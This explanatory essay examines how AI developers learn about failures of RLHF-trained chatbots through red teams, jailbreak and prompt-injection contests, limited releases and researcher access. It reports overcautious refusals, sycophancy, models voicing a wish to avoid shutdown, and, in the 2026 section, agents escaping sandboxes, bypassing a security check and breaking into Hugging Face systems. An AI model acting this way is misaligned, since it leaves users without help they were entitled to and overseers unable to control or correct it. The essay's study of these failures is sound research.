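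A great many such people began using ChatGPT less than three months later. In its first weeks, users got it to give instructions for making methamphetamine and hot-wiring cars, despite training meant to prevent this. The comparison with Redwood's system is loose, because that system didn't use RLHF, and filtering stories is a different problem from making a chatbot refuse. But the two cases are similar in that training against known attacks made failures harder to produce, yet people with other ideas still produced them.

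Members of the public far outnumbered the people either team had hired, tried a much wider range of ideas, and posted their results publicly. That quickly gave OpenAI many specific failures to train against. But researchers had already published the general lesson. Ganguli and colleagues had reported that their RLHF models still gave many harmful answers, and Redwood had reported that it did not eliminate failures on a task far simpler than conversation.

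### The experts who tested GPT-4

OpenAI began recruiting experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release. The system card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that more than 50 took part, from fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, law, education and healthcare. Over several rounds, they tested early versions of the model and versions with safeguards still in development.

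The red teamers' findings led to further safety research and to some of the changes OpenAI made before launch. The early version would answer requests for help with violence and crime that the launch version refused. OpenAI acknowledged that most testers had advanced education or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries. It also thought its way of recruiting them favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

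Sycophancy, a tendency to repeat back a user's preferred answer, appears only in a footnote of the card, which adds that it can get worse as models grow. The main list of risks includes overreliance, meaning excessive trust in the model. OpenAI therefore knew about both problems in March 2023, but the list of experts suggests it was mainly worried about dangerous knowledge, misuse and bias.

The card also contains evidence in favour of learning from released products. OpenAI used data from earlier models, including ChatGPT, to reduce GPT-4's tendency to make things up, and data from earlier use to make it resist more attacks. On internal tests, GPT-4 did 19 percentage points better than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding false claims about the world, and 29 points better at avoiding additions to a text it was supposed to stick to. The card doesn't separate the effect of user data from the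 effect of a more capable model, so having customers may have helped a lot or only a little.

### Worst cases and typical cases

OpenAI also called for measuring how common risky behaviour was in different models. A red team cannot measure this, because it searches for the worst case instead of taking a representative sample of conversations.

Red teaming and sampling real conversations can rank models in opposite orders. One model might almost never misbehave in ordinary use but break within ten minutes when an expert attacks it. Another might resist every expert but flatter one customer in ten. The second model would do better with a red team but worse in a sample of real conversations. If the worry is criminal misuse, the red team's result matters more, since criminals will also search for the worst case. For flattery, the sample matters more, because the people affected aren't trying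 to cause it.

In Redwood's experiment, a contractor could produce a passage that fooled the original filter in about 20 minutes, while someone reading ordinary passages would have had to read about 50,000 to find one it missed. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because contractors could submit any passage that the filter rated less than 5 percent likely to contain an injury, while the test on ordinary passages used a cutoff of about 0.2 percent. Deliberately searching for a rare failure is still clearly much faster than reading ordinary passages, but it doesn't show how rare the failure is.

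Public competitions have since made the search much larger. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break specified rules. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4 percent) succeeded, but every model repeatedly broke every type of rule in the contest. If attempts were independent and each had a 3.4 percent chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

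The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later contest, sponsored by the UK's AI Security Institute and several leading developers, that tested attacks that reach a model through material it reads for its user. In the published results, 464 people held 271,588 chats with 13 models and submitted 67,634 attacks, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 13 percent of submissions but 3 percent of chats, because participants could practise before submitting. Both rates are useful mainly for comparing models that faced the same attackers under the same rules, and the organisers hid the models' names to make that comparison fairer. Neither rate is the chance that such an attack will succeed against an ordinary user's assistant.

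The difficulty of the task matters just as much. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest run by the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box, in which 217 of the 504 people who registered took part. About 98 percent of the participants solved the introductory challenge, and about 34 percent solved the last one.

These contests are strong evidence that models can still be pushed into breaking their rules, several years after ChatGPT's release. They are much weaker evidence about RLHF, because the models had gone through many kinds of training. The contests were also about security, so nobody had a reason to report that a model had praised a bad idea.

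### How a personality update can fall outside the brief

The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) names the outside red teamers who tested the model for its first release that year. In its post-mortem on the sycophantic April 2025 update, OpenAI said it uses red teams for frontier models and for those "introducing risky new product surfaces".

The April update changed the behaviour of a model that had been public for almost a year, in a product that people already used. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce it in advance. The company doesn't explicitly say that no red team saw the update, but its own rule did not require one to. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, a commentary on the episode, interprets the rule the same way. Ahmad and colleagues had warned five months earlier that red-team findings can go out of date because released models change often. OpenAI now accepts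 in its post-mortem that no launch is small.

A red team with the usual instructions might have missed the problem anyway. Somebody looking for help with a cyberattack would hardly notice that the model was also complimentary. The problem was that flattery had become more common, and even a tester looking for it could have found it in both the old version and the new one. Suppose the old version flattered people in 5 percent of conversations about their plans and the new one did so in 30 percent. A tester who held 100 such conversations with each would almost certainly find examples in both, and could truthfully report that both versions flattered people without mentioning the increase.

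To detect an increase, a developer has to give both versions the same prompts and count the failures. With 200 prompts, the expected counts would be 10 and 60, an obvious difference. Turning a red team's examples into automated tests is most useful here, because a developer can run those tests on every update, however minor. OpenAI had no such count for the April update.

### Whether a wider brief would solve this

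A developer can tell its red team to look for sycophancy and dependence, and OpenAI had the idea before the April update. In November 2024, Ahmad and colleagues published a list of questions for red teams to consider. One is whether a model is more able or more willing to form emotional attachments or give sensitive personal advice. The questions on medicine and law cover overconfidence. But the list is only illustrative, and the paper doesn't report what any team found about attachment.

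Firmer evidence came later in 2025, when Anthropic published results from tests of its own models and OpenAI's in simulated settings. Anthropic looked for sycophancy, among other behaviours, and found some sycophancy in every model except OpenAI's o3. This shows that outsiders can look for flattery without a company's customer data. However, the tests were a developer's simulations and involved no hired testers. The results also came out after GPT-4o had made the problem famous, so they don't show that anyone would have given sycophancy the same priority a year earlier.

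The change is harder to see among human red teams. The big contests of 2025 and 2026 concentrated on security, perhaps because a leaked secret is easier to score than an unhealthy attachment. Judges in a contest on flattery would have to decide when sympathy becomes excessive, and Anthropic's reviewers did not agree very well even on whether a chatbot had said something bad.

Two of the limits would remain whatever the instructions were. A tester can describe a failing marriage or a plan to stop taking medication, but won't lose the marriage or miss the doses, and has no reason to want the chatbot's approval. Testers also use the chatbot only briefly. Anthropic's workers mostly held conversations of up to four turns, and the main rounds of the 2026 contest lasted two weeks. By a rough count, all 324 of Anthropic's workers together exchanged fewer messages with its models than the 19 people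 in Moore and colleagues' study of delusional spirals exchanged with their chatbots.

A red team hired for a short time can still test how a model treats long-term users. Testers can pretend to be lonely and see whether the model discourages them from calling a friend, or they can start from the records of someone who came to harm. They can report that a model encourages dependence, but they won't become dependent themselves, so they cannot tell the developer how many customers would.

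## What can limited releases and research access to an API show?

A developer can release a model to a small group of customers, watch how they use it, and gradually widen the group. Unlike hired testers, these customers have a stake in the model's answers. The developer can also let outside researchers examine things that customers can't, such as versions of the model from earlier in its training. Early customers are most useful for learning how common a failure is, while researchers' additional access is most useful for finding its cause.

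### GPT-2, GPT-3 and InstructGPT

In 2019, OpenAI gradually released GPT-2, a language model that continued text. It published four versions of increasing size over nine months and used the time to study possible harms, internally and with outside partners, as Irene Solaiman describes in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). According to OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company held back the larger versions because it feared people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. It later published those versions, partly because it had found minimal evidence of misuse.

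That evidence was weaker than it sounds, because anyone could download the published versions and run them where OpenAI could not monitor their use. GPT-2's users also could not have revealed anything about RLHF, since OpenAI had trained the model only to predict the next word. OpenAI's researchers did build the "smart copiers" of 2019 from one version of GPT-2, but they used paid raters and did not need public users.

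OpenAI kept GPT-3, the next model, on its own computers. People used it through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send prompts to a model and receive its answers. *Sharing Powerful AI Models* (Shevlane, 2022) reports that companies needed OpenAI's approval to build GPT-3 into their products, and that OpenAI banned some uses, such as targeted political advertising. Because every prompt passed through its computers, OpenAI could check how customers used the model and cut off those who broke the rules.

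InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF, reached customers through the same API. Most of its training prompts came from people using earlier versions through the API, and paid contractors ranked the answers. In a March 2022 paper, OpenAI reported that the model sometimes accepted a false premise in a question and sometimes hedged when the question was simple. Accepting a false premise is close to sycophancy, and Yang and colleagues later counted it as such in one of their tests. So OpenAI had real requests, a model trained with RLHF and a published list of the model's failures several months before it had a consumer chatbot.

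In the same month, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) made a strong case for learning from customers. The company wrote that deployment had taught it "far more than would have been possible through research alone" about safety and misuse. Misuse of the API often took forms that OpenAI had feared less than political disinformation, such as spam for dubious medical products. The pattern continued after ChatGPT appeared. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Llama Is Out of the Bag* lists students cheating on homework, a science fiction magazine overrun by machine-written submissions, and a university that sent condolences written by a chatbot after a shooting. The people responsible mostly wanted to save time or make money, and did not intend to hurt anyone.

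OpenAI was selling access to the API, so it had an interest in this conclusion, and nobody knows what it would have found by putting the same effort into research. Even if OpenAI was right, its customers in March 2022 were mainly developers and companies. Its experience supports releasing a model to some real users, but is little help in judging whether hundreds of millions are necessary.

Monitoring an API also provides evidence about misuse, which companies notice differently from most failures of RLHF. Checking for rule violations can catch a spammer, but it won't reveal that a model overpraised a customer's business plan, because the customer broke no rule and has no complaint. OpenAI could have monitored the API carefully for years without learning how often its models flattered people, unless someone had decided to measure it.

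### What a small group of customers can measure

If a developer does count failures, a limited release can measure the common ones precisely. Suppose that 10,000 customers each let the developer examine one conversation, and the model is sycophantic in 9 percent of them, the rate Anthropic found when people asked Claude for personal guidance. The margin of error would be about 0.6 percentage points, small enough for the developer to compare two versions of a model or decide whether to delay a launch.

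Rare failures are harder to measure. Anthropic found severe potential for distorted beliefs at a rate that would produce only seven or eight cases in a sample of 10,000, too few to show reliably whether a new version had doubled the rate.

A bigger problem is that early customers may want different things from later ones. Suppose a model flatters people in 20 percent of personal conversations and 1 percent of conversations about programming. If programming makes up 90 percent of use during the limited release, the developer will measure an overall rate of 2.9 percent. If the public then uses the chatbot equally for both, the rate will be 10.5 percent, although the model hasn't changed. A developer can correct for this by measuring each kind of conversation separately, if it knows what the public will talk about. OpenAI had underestimated how many people asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice,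 and a limited release would not have corrected that underestimate if the early users were mostly programmers.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 survey, acknowledges that a staged release may not reveal every use of a model. It suggests letting a neutral third party choose who gets early access, so that the group is more varied than the one a developer would pick. For a chatbot, that could mean including lonely people, teenagers' parents or patients with chronic illnesses, and asking their permission to study their conversations.

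The length of the release also matters. Solaiman notes that releases have no standard length and that serious research on social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. Kirk and colleagues needed four weeks to see people tire of a warm chatbot while growing more attached to it, so a preview of a few days would probably have made the warm version look better than it was.

### Bing's chatbot

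On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened a limited preview of a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Within days, users were posting conversations in which the chatbot insulted them, and it told a New York Times journalist that it loved him. In a blog post on 15 February, Microsoft reported that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or provoke answers in a tone the company had not intended. Microsoft said it had to build such a product in the open because it could not do so solely in a laboratory.

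Microsoft may well have been surprised by how people wanted to use the chatbot, and early users are good at revealing unexpected uses. But a tester can ask 15 questions in an afternoon, so once somebody has thought of testing long conversations, finding this failure doesn't require many users or much money.

Microsoft may also have had an earlier warning. In a post dated November 2022, a user of its support forum complained about a rude chatbot called "Sidney", and the Bing chatbot's code name was Sydney. This is only one person's account, and it may concern a different model, because Microsoft said it had used the name for a chat feature based on earlier models. If the post does describe the same problem, that problem had already appeared in a much smaller test, and Microsoft either missed the report or did not act on it.

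It is unclear whether Bing's behaviour was a failure of RLHF. The independent writer Gwern Branwen argued at the time that the chatbot behaved like a model that had not been through RLHF, and Microsoft did not publish a description of its training that would have settled the question. Bing is therefore decent evidence that a limited release can expose erratic behaviour, but we can't confidently count it among RLHF's failures. More users would not have resolved this, because the question was about how the model was trained.

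### What researchers need

The idea of structured access comes from Shevlane, whose main example was the GPT-3 API. He argues that it helps with a familiar problem in technology policy, which is that a technology's effects often become clear too late to reverse. A developer that keeps the model on its own computers can still withdraw it. Researchers had meanwhile used the API to measure how truthful GPT-3 was and look for bias.

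He also proposed giving researchers more access than ordinary customers have, including special logins and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in its training). He made these proposals in January 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

To study how researchers accessed models, Bucknall and Trager collected 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023). Five of the 15 papers that tested models' abilities or safety relied entirely on an API. None of the 19 papers on alignment (making models behave as people want) did so. Eleven of those used a model built by the researchers' own organisation, and eight used open models. Almost three quarters of the alignment papers involved fine-tuning a model, which the APIs of the time allowed only in limited ways.

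The sample probably exaggerates the importance of working at a company, because Bucknall and Trager began with papers from five organisations that do AI research and then added papers that cited those papers. But their interviews support the same conclusion. Seven researchers, all based mainly at universities, said that access strongly influenced which projects they took on. Some had dropped projects because the behaviour they wanted to study appeared only in the largest models, which they could not examine closely.

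Eight of the 12 complained about missing information, and two of Bucknall and Trager's examples concern RLHF directly. In November 2022, a writer using the name janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which tried to explain a model's behaviour as an effect of RLHF. Several credible sources later told janus that the model had not been trained with RLHF, which made the explanation irrelevant. In the other case, Jerry Wei and colleagues wanted to know how training a model to follow instructions had changed it. They did not compare InstructGPT with GPT-3 because they could not tell whether the two had started from the same model.

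More conversations would not have solved either problem. The researchers lacked a few facts about training that OpenAI could have supplied in a sentence. OpenAI later published a list matching the models in its papers to those in its API, which one interviewee called hugely helpful.

### Access for each question about RLHF

By 2026, much of the discussion had shifted to what developers should give to outside evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels of access:

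- At level 1, evaluators can send prompts and read the answers. They can also do this with checkpoints, with the safety filters switched off, and with a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests.
- Level 2 adds fine-tuning on the evaluators' own data and the probabilities that the model assigns to each word.
- Level 3 adds the model's internal activity, fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluators choose, and a detailed account of the training data.

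Charnock and colleagues were thinking of dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so applying their levels to RLHF takes some interpretation. The table lists questions about a chatbot's flattery, what an outsider would need to answer each one, and the lowest level that provides it.

| Question | What an outsider needs | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model flatter people? | Prompts and answers | 1 |
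| Did an update make it worse? | Prompts and answers from both versions | 1, if the old version is still available |
| Did RLHF increase it? | Checkpoints from just before and just after RLHF | 1, if it includes both checkpoints |
| Would more fine-tuning reduce it? | Fine-tuning, with tests before and after | 2 |
| Did raters prefer flattering answers? | The raters' comparisons | 3, in part |
| Did the reward model prefer them? | The reward model's scores | Not included |
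| Did overoptimization make answers worse? | The reward model's scores, checkpoints from during RLHF, and separate ratings of quality | Not included, apart from the checkpoints |
| How often does it happen to customers? | A sample of real conversations, or the developer's own count | Not included |

The first two questions are easy to answer from outside. Anyone with an ordinary customer account can test a released model for flattery, and level 1 would let evaluators do so before release. A team with a standard sycophancy test could have run it on the April 2025 version of GPT-4o and its predecessor within a day or so.

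Whether researchers can tell if RLHF is responsible for a failure depends on which checkpoints they get. Some outsiders could apparently compare GPT-4 with its raw version. Commenters on *Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 forum post, recall that OpenAI gave the raw model to outside researchers quite freely in about 2023. Most had little use for it because the finished model was so much more capable. But comparing the raw and finished models can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the supervised fine-tuning before it, and most of the sycophancy in Yang and colleagues' open models had already appeared by the end of that stage. A helpful-only model doesn't solve this either, because it may have had a good deal of RLHF to make it helpful.

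Researchers could use checkpoints saved during RLHF to see whether people's opinion of the answers rose and then fell. But without the reward model's scores, they could not tell whether overoptimization or something else, such as a change in the training data, caused the decline.

Outsiders could test a reward model without having a copy of it, as long as they could submit a prompt and an answer and receive the score. They could take 200 prompts, have the starting model write 1,000 answers to each, and find the highest-scoring answer among the first 10, the first 100 and all 1,000. They would then pay people to judge the 600 selected answers. If people preferred the winners from 100 answers to the winners from 1,000, selecting for higher scores would have started to produce worse answers. This is the best-of-n method that Gao and colleagues used, with people in place of their artificial judge.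 It would show where more optimisation was likely to lead, though not how far the developer's real training had gone.

The same scores could reveal a preference for flattery before any RLHF. Researchers could write a frank and a flattering answer to each of several hundred questions and check which kind scores higher on average. Shapira and colleagues attribute amplified sycophancy to such a preference. A developer can run this test internally at almost no cost, whether or not it lets outsiders do so.

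### What evaluators get in practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, commits the companies that sign it to giving outside evaluators appropriate access, information and time. The Code doesn't define appropriate access in detail. Charnock and colleagues believe level 1 is the minimum it requires, but acknowledge that others could read it differently.

The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers found no public record of a company giving evaluators more than 20 business days, or of an outside evaluator trying level 3 methods on a closed model. Some companies had gone beyond level 1 in particular cases. For instance, OpenAI and Anthropic gave government institutes in the UK and the US details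 of their safety filters so that the institutes could look for weaknesses.

Evaluating every release for twenty business days would be a heavy burden for a company that updates its chatbot often. GPT-4o had five major updates in about a year, so separate evaluations of that length would have taken 100 working days, or around 40 percent of the year. But testing for a known failure such as flattery is far quicker than searching for an unknown one, so a company could allow a day to test each update for known failures and reserve the twenty-day evaluation for new models.

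Testing for flattery may also fall outside the evaluators' remit. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists sycophancy and reward hacking among the behaviours that outside evaluators test for. The report, from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. According to the report, there was still no shared international standard for giving outsiders access to the most advanced models, so an evaluator might test for sycophancy on one model and lack the time or permission to do so on the next.

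The developers' own programmes mostly serve purposes other than studying how RLHF changed a model. One OpenAI programme subsidises researchers' use of its API, which helps with questions that need only prompts and the model's answers. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program let approved organisations use models for security work that the normal filters might block.

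Access also varies between models. Commenters on *Model access for third-parties* noted that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had said publicly that OpenAI let it test GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual restrictions before release. One also wrote that Apollo Research, another evaluator, could not use Anthropic's Claude Fable without its strict filters on AI research. These are forum comments, and the arrangements may have changed since, but they suggest that access still depended heavily on what each company was willing to grant.

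### Why developers restrict access

Developers have good reason to worry about leaks. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers copies of its language model LLaMA, and the full model ended up on a public file-sharing network. In 2022, Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion on the company's own computers before a planned public release, but somebody leaked the model after 12 days. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) point out in *Position Paper* that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

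Structured access is a reasonable answer to this danger because researchers never receive a copy of the model. They can send their code to the developer's computers and get back the results, but other risks remain. With enough answers from a model, a competitor can train a cheaper imitation. People can also use word probabilities to infer details of a model's design, and Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with extensive access to its internal activity could roughly reconstruct the model. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous form of access, since someone could use it to remove safeguards or plant hidden behaviour.

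Their recommended precautions include restricting access to the components of RLHF, as a defence against attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The concern is plausible because someone who could query a reward model might search for harmful answers that it scores highly, and training would have done little to discourage those answers. But the restriction would also stop outsiders from studying overoptimization in the models people actually use. A developer could reduce the danger by limiting the number of queries, approving the prompts in advance and giving access only to vetted researchers. These limits would still allow the test with 200 prompts.

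Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it withheld GPT-4's size and training method. Disclosing details of the training data could expose a company to legal trouble, and providing access takes computing power and staff time. Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries handle similar problems with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts that expire automatically and a staff member who coordinates the visit. They think companies could already offer level 2 access without serious security risks. That is probably true for a handful of established evaluators, but offering it to the hundreds of university researchers who might want to study RLHF would be harder, because somebody would have to vet them all.

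Kembery and colleagues argue that if current models are fairly safe but later ones may not be, researchers should study the current ones now, and that restricting access could waste this opportunity. Restrictions already delay research on RLHF, since outsiders still can't trace sycophancy through GPT-4o's training the way Yang and colleagues did with their open models.

Researchers who depend on a company's goodwill may also hesitate to criticise it. The 2021 survey on foundation models warned that auditors might fear losing early access if they published unflattering results, and proposed that an independent board decide who gets that access. Five years later, commenters on *Model access for third-parties* disagreed about whether evaluators should disclose which models they could use without restrictions. One thought disclosure would lead other groups to pester the companies for the same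 access, which could make the companies less willing to grant it. Another replied that companies can easily refuse such requests, and that evaluators should not make the companies' arguments for them.

Sharing older models could avoid some of these objections. The versions of GPT-4o from spring 2025 are now far behind the best models, so their reward models and checkpoints should be less useful to a competitor or a criminal. Outside researchers could use them to test whether the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal made GPT-4o more sycophantic, or whether the other changes were enough on their own to do so. OpenAI might still object that some of the same methods and data remain in use, and *Model access for third-parties* says that companies have not been very willing to share even their retired models.

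## What do developers learn from a model they use but do not sell?

Developers have the reward scores, checkpoints and training records that outside researchers struggle to get. They can also have paid workers and their own staff study a model for months before selling it. Anthropic did this in 2022, when it had a working version of Claude but no product. That year is the closest thing to a natural experiment on learning about RLHF without customers.

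### Claude before its release

According to NDTV, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast that the company had an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT, and held it back for fear of starting an arms race. Thompson (2023) writes in *Timeline from OpenAI to Anthropic to Claude-Next* that the first version finished training in August 2022 and was then available inside the company. Selected outside researchers also had access that year, according to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*. NDTV dates Claude's launch to March 2023, so people used the model for roughly seven months before Anthropic sold it.

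Only the months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are a clean test, because afterwards Anthropic's staff could read about a rival's failures in the news. But Anthropic had been training other assistants with RLHF since at least that spring, and the papers it published within weeks of ChatGPT's release must have relied mostly on earlier work. Its 2022 papers draw mainly on experiments and conversations with paid crowdworkers, so they are better evidence about whether a company needs customers than about what employees notice when they use a model for their own work.

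### Over-caution and hidden errors

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), published seven months before ChatGPT's release, describes how Anthropic trained assistants of up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and saw two answers at each turn. They picked the better answer when asking for help and the worse one when trying to provoke harmful answers, so the researchers could see how badly a model might behave.

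Many early versions of the model overreacted to anything remotely sensitive, such as by recommending therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers compared the reward scores of the model's answers with those of the answers in the training data. The model's answers scored near the top of the range on harmful requests, but only about average on requests for help. The researchers concluded that training had gone too far on harmlessness and not far enough on helpfulness.

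Bai and colleagues blamed the refusals on their own instructions. A flat refusal is an easy way to avoid harm. Because workers on the harmful prompts always picked the worse answer, the data rarely showed a good reply to a harmful request, such as one that explains the problem and tries to change the person's mind. Training on more requests for help partly solved the problem. They did not repeat the experiment with the opposite instruction, so their diagnosis is plausible but unproven. Customers' complaints about refusals could not have led to this diagnosis, because customers don't know how workers labelled the data. By 2023, when chatbots refused to explain how to kill a Linux process, the general problem had been in print for about a year.

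By December 2022 Anthropic had published another approach. *Constitutional AI* (2022) started with assistants trained with RLHF only to be helpful, then trained them to be harmless using an AI's judgements instead of crowdworkers'.

Bai and colleagues also saw raters reward errors. They had told the crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but the workers often preferred answers with web addresses that didn't work, which are among the easiest falsehoods to check. In an example the researchers wrote themselves, about American presidential elections, the reward model scored a confident answer with subtle errors much higher than one that admitted ignorance and suggested Google.

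In that example, the reward model had learned only from text written by models, and the honest answer was no use to anyone. RLHF also improved the larger models' scores on a test of truthfulness. The example therefore shows that the reward could favour a misleading answer, but not that RLHF made the assistants less honest overall. Bai and colleagues still clearly warned that raters no longer penalise errors once they become subtle enough.

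### Fresh ratings without customers

A consumer product gives its developer a steady supply of feedback on the latest model. Developers need this feedback because a reward model becomes unreliable when it scores answers that are better than those it learned from. Bai and colleagues tested this by splitting their comparisons in half and fitting a reward model to each half. They trained an assistant against one reward model and scored its answers with both. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores. This test may understate the problem, since two reward models fitted to similar judgements can share the same flaws.

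Anthropic addressed this by giving crowdworkers newly trained models roughly once a week, for about five weeks, and retraining with the new comparisons. The table shows the project's three datasets and how often the final reward model predicted the workers' choices.

| Source of the answers | Comparisons on helpfulness | Comparisons on harm | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early assistant, before RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
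| Early assistant, with a reward model picking the best of several answers | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| RLHF models, updated about weekly | 22,000 | None | 67% |

The falling accuracy suggests that better answers are harder to tell apart. To check whether the fresh data helped, the team trained two assistants for helpfulness on about 44,000 comparisons each, one using only the first set and the other an even mixture of all three. Crowdworkers preferred the second assistant. When Gao and colleagues calculated later that year that fresh feedback should help, this experiment with paid workers had already given the idea some support.

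These workers were a narrow group, however. About 20 of them had produced some 80 percent of the data when Anthropic first reviewed their work, and crowdworkers agreed with the company's researchers only about 63 percent of the time. Developers can use weekly feedback from such a group to train a reward model to distinguish good answers from better ones, but they can't learn from it which answers a different group of people would reward.

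### Sycophancy in the models of 2022

In December 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published a much wider set of tests, including some for sycophancy. In the sycophancy tests, a user briefly describes themselves in a way that suggests certain views, then asks for the model's opinion on philosophy, politics or research into language models. A neutral model scores 50 percent, agreeing with the user as often as it disagrees.

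Perez and colleagues compared models of different sizes and with different amounts of RLHF. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, matched the user's view more than 90 percent of the time on questions about philosophy and language research. Size strongly affected how often models did this, but the amount of RLHF had little effect, so RLHF had neither created nor removed the behaviour. Models with more RLHF did express stronger political views and more often said they wanted to avoid being shut down.

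*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined how a 52-billion-parameter assistant from this research changed during reinforcement learning. As training went on, the assistant increasingly told people what they seemed to want to hear, both in its factual answers and in its feedback on their work. Its tendency to repeat users' mistakes showed no clear trend. RLHF can therefore increase some kinds of sycophancy but not others, and a single test may miss the effect. The study came out after ChatGPT, but the assistant dated from 2022, and tracking it through training did not require customers.

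When Yang and colleagues ran Perez's tests on three families of open models, they got a different result. In every family, the raw model was less sycophantic than any later version. The two results may be compatible. Most of the open models' sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Bai and colleagues' assistants skipped that stage, except for a step that worked much like a standing prompt. Perez's models were probably trained the same way. If so, comparing models with more and less RLHF isolated its effect better than comparing a finished chatbot with its raw version.

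Results can vary with model size, which is a reason to study large models directly. Shapira and colleagues cite later studies that also found more sycophancy in larger models. Anthropic also found that RLHF made small models worse at standard language tests but improved those with 13 and 52 billion parameters. A university group with only small models could have concluded that RLHF damages a model's abilities.

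### DeepMind's Sparrow

DeepMind also studied a chatbot that it did not sell. In September 2022, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues introduced Sparrow in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They built it on a model with 70 billion parameters and tested it with paid participants. They gave it 23 rules, such as not offering financial advice and not claiming to have feelings. Because the original model seldom produced harmful language unless someone provoked it, they based the rules on published research about possible harms. With the rule about feelings, they anticipated the claims of sentience that Moore and colleagues later found in the chat histories of harmed users.

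In some conversations, participants chose the best of several answers. In others, they tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule. The team trained one reward model on the preferences and another on the rule-breaking, so it could train Sparrow with either or both. Training on preferences alone made the answers much more popular but led Sparrow to break rules more often. Adding the reward for following rules reduced the rule-breaking, as did including hostile conversations in the training. OpenAI later suspected a similar conflict between rewards in GPT-4o, but its post-mortem contains no such comparison.

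When people tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, its best version did so in 8 percent of conversations. Training did not improve how well it followed several rules, including those on stereotypes, insults, and medical and legal advice. One reason may be that Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these rules to protect their participants' well-being. They also suspected that people who had never worked on the rules unknowingly preferred answers that broke them.

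To make errors easier to catch, the researchers let Sparrow search the web and show the passage it had relied on. When it did, participants judged the answer plausible and supported by the passage 78 percent of the time. A supported answer could still be false if the passage was wrong, so the researchers checked 100 ordinary conversations themselves and rated about 80 percent of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true.

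The team also looked for side effects such as stereotyping. Sparrow's average score on ambiguous questions rose from 0.05 to 0.10 during reinforcement learning, on a scale where 0 is an even balance and 1 means always choosing the stereotype. Much of the increase seems to have come because Sparrow became less likely to say it didn't know. A customer would have had little chance of noticing this, because each answer could look reasonable by itself.

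### OpenAI's agents in 2026

By 2026, OpenAI was using unreleased models as agents, which carry out long tasks by running programs and using other software. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described problems with a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one internal evaluation, the model had instructions to post its results only to an internal channel, but it escaped its sandbox, a closed environment meant to prevent outside access, and published them on a public website. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and got around a security check that had blocked it.

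OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour, so it paused internal use. It turned the incidents into new tests and built a monitor that follows a whole task instead of judging each action separately. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained the new model to do better. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. The company acknowledged that the model might not repeat the same actions in a replay, so this is only an approximate test of the fix.

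These incidents are not evidence about RLHF. OpenAI attributed them to the model's persistence and did not trace them to human ratings. Training that automatically rewards solved problems could encourage a model to get around obstacles, whatever people thought of its answers.

OpenAI concluded that the experience reinforced the value of "iterative deployment", its term for releasing models in stages and learning from their use. But only people inside the company had access. The incidents are evidence for using a model for real work under close monitoring before releasing it more widely, but they don't show that the next stage has to include the public.

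A model used only inside a company can still affect people outside it. Several people copied the method that OpenAI's agent had published. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* recounts a separate, more serious case in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Internal research therefore carries a risk to outsiders that a trial of a simple chatbot does not.

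### The release that OpenAI cancelled

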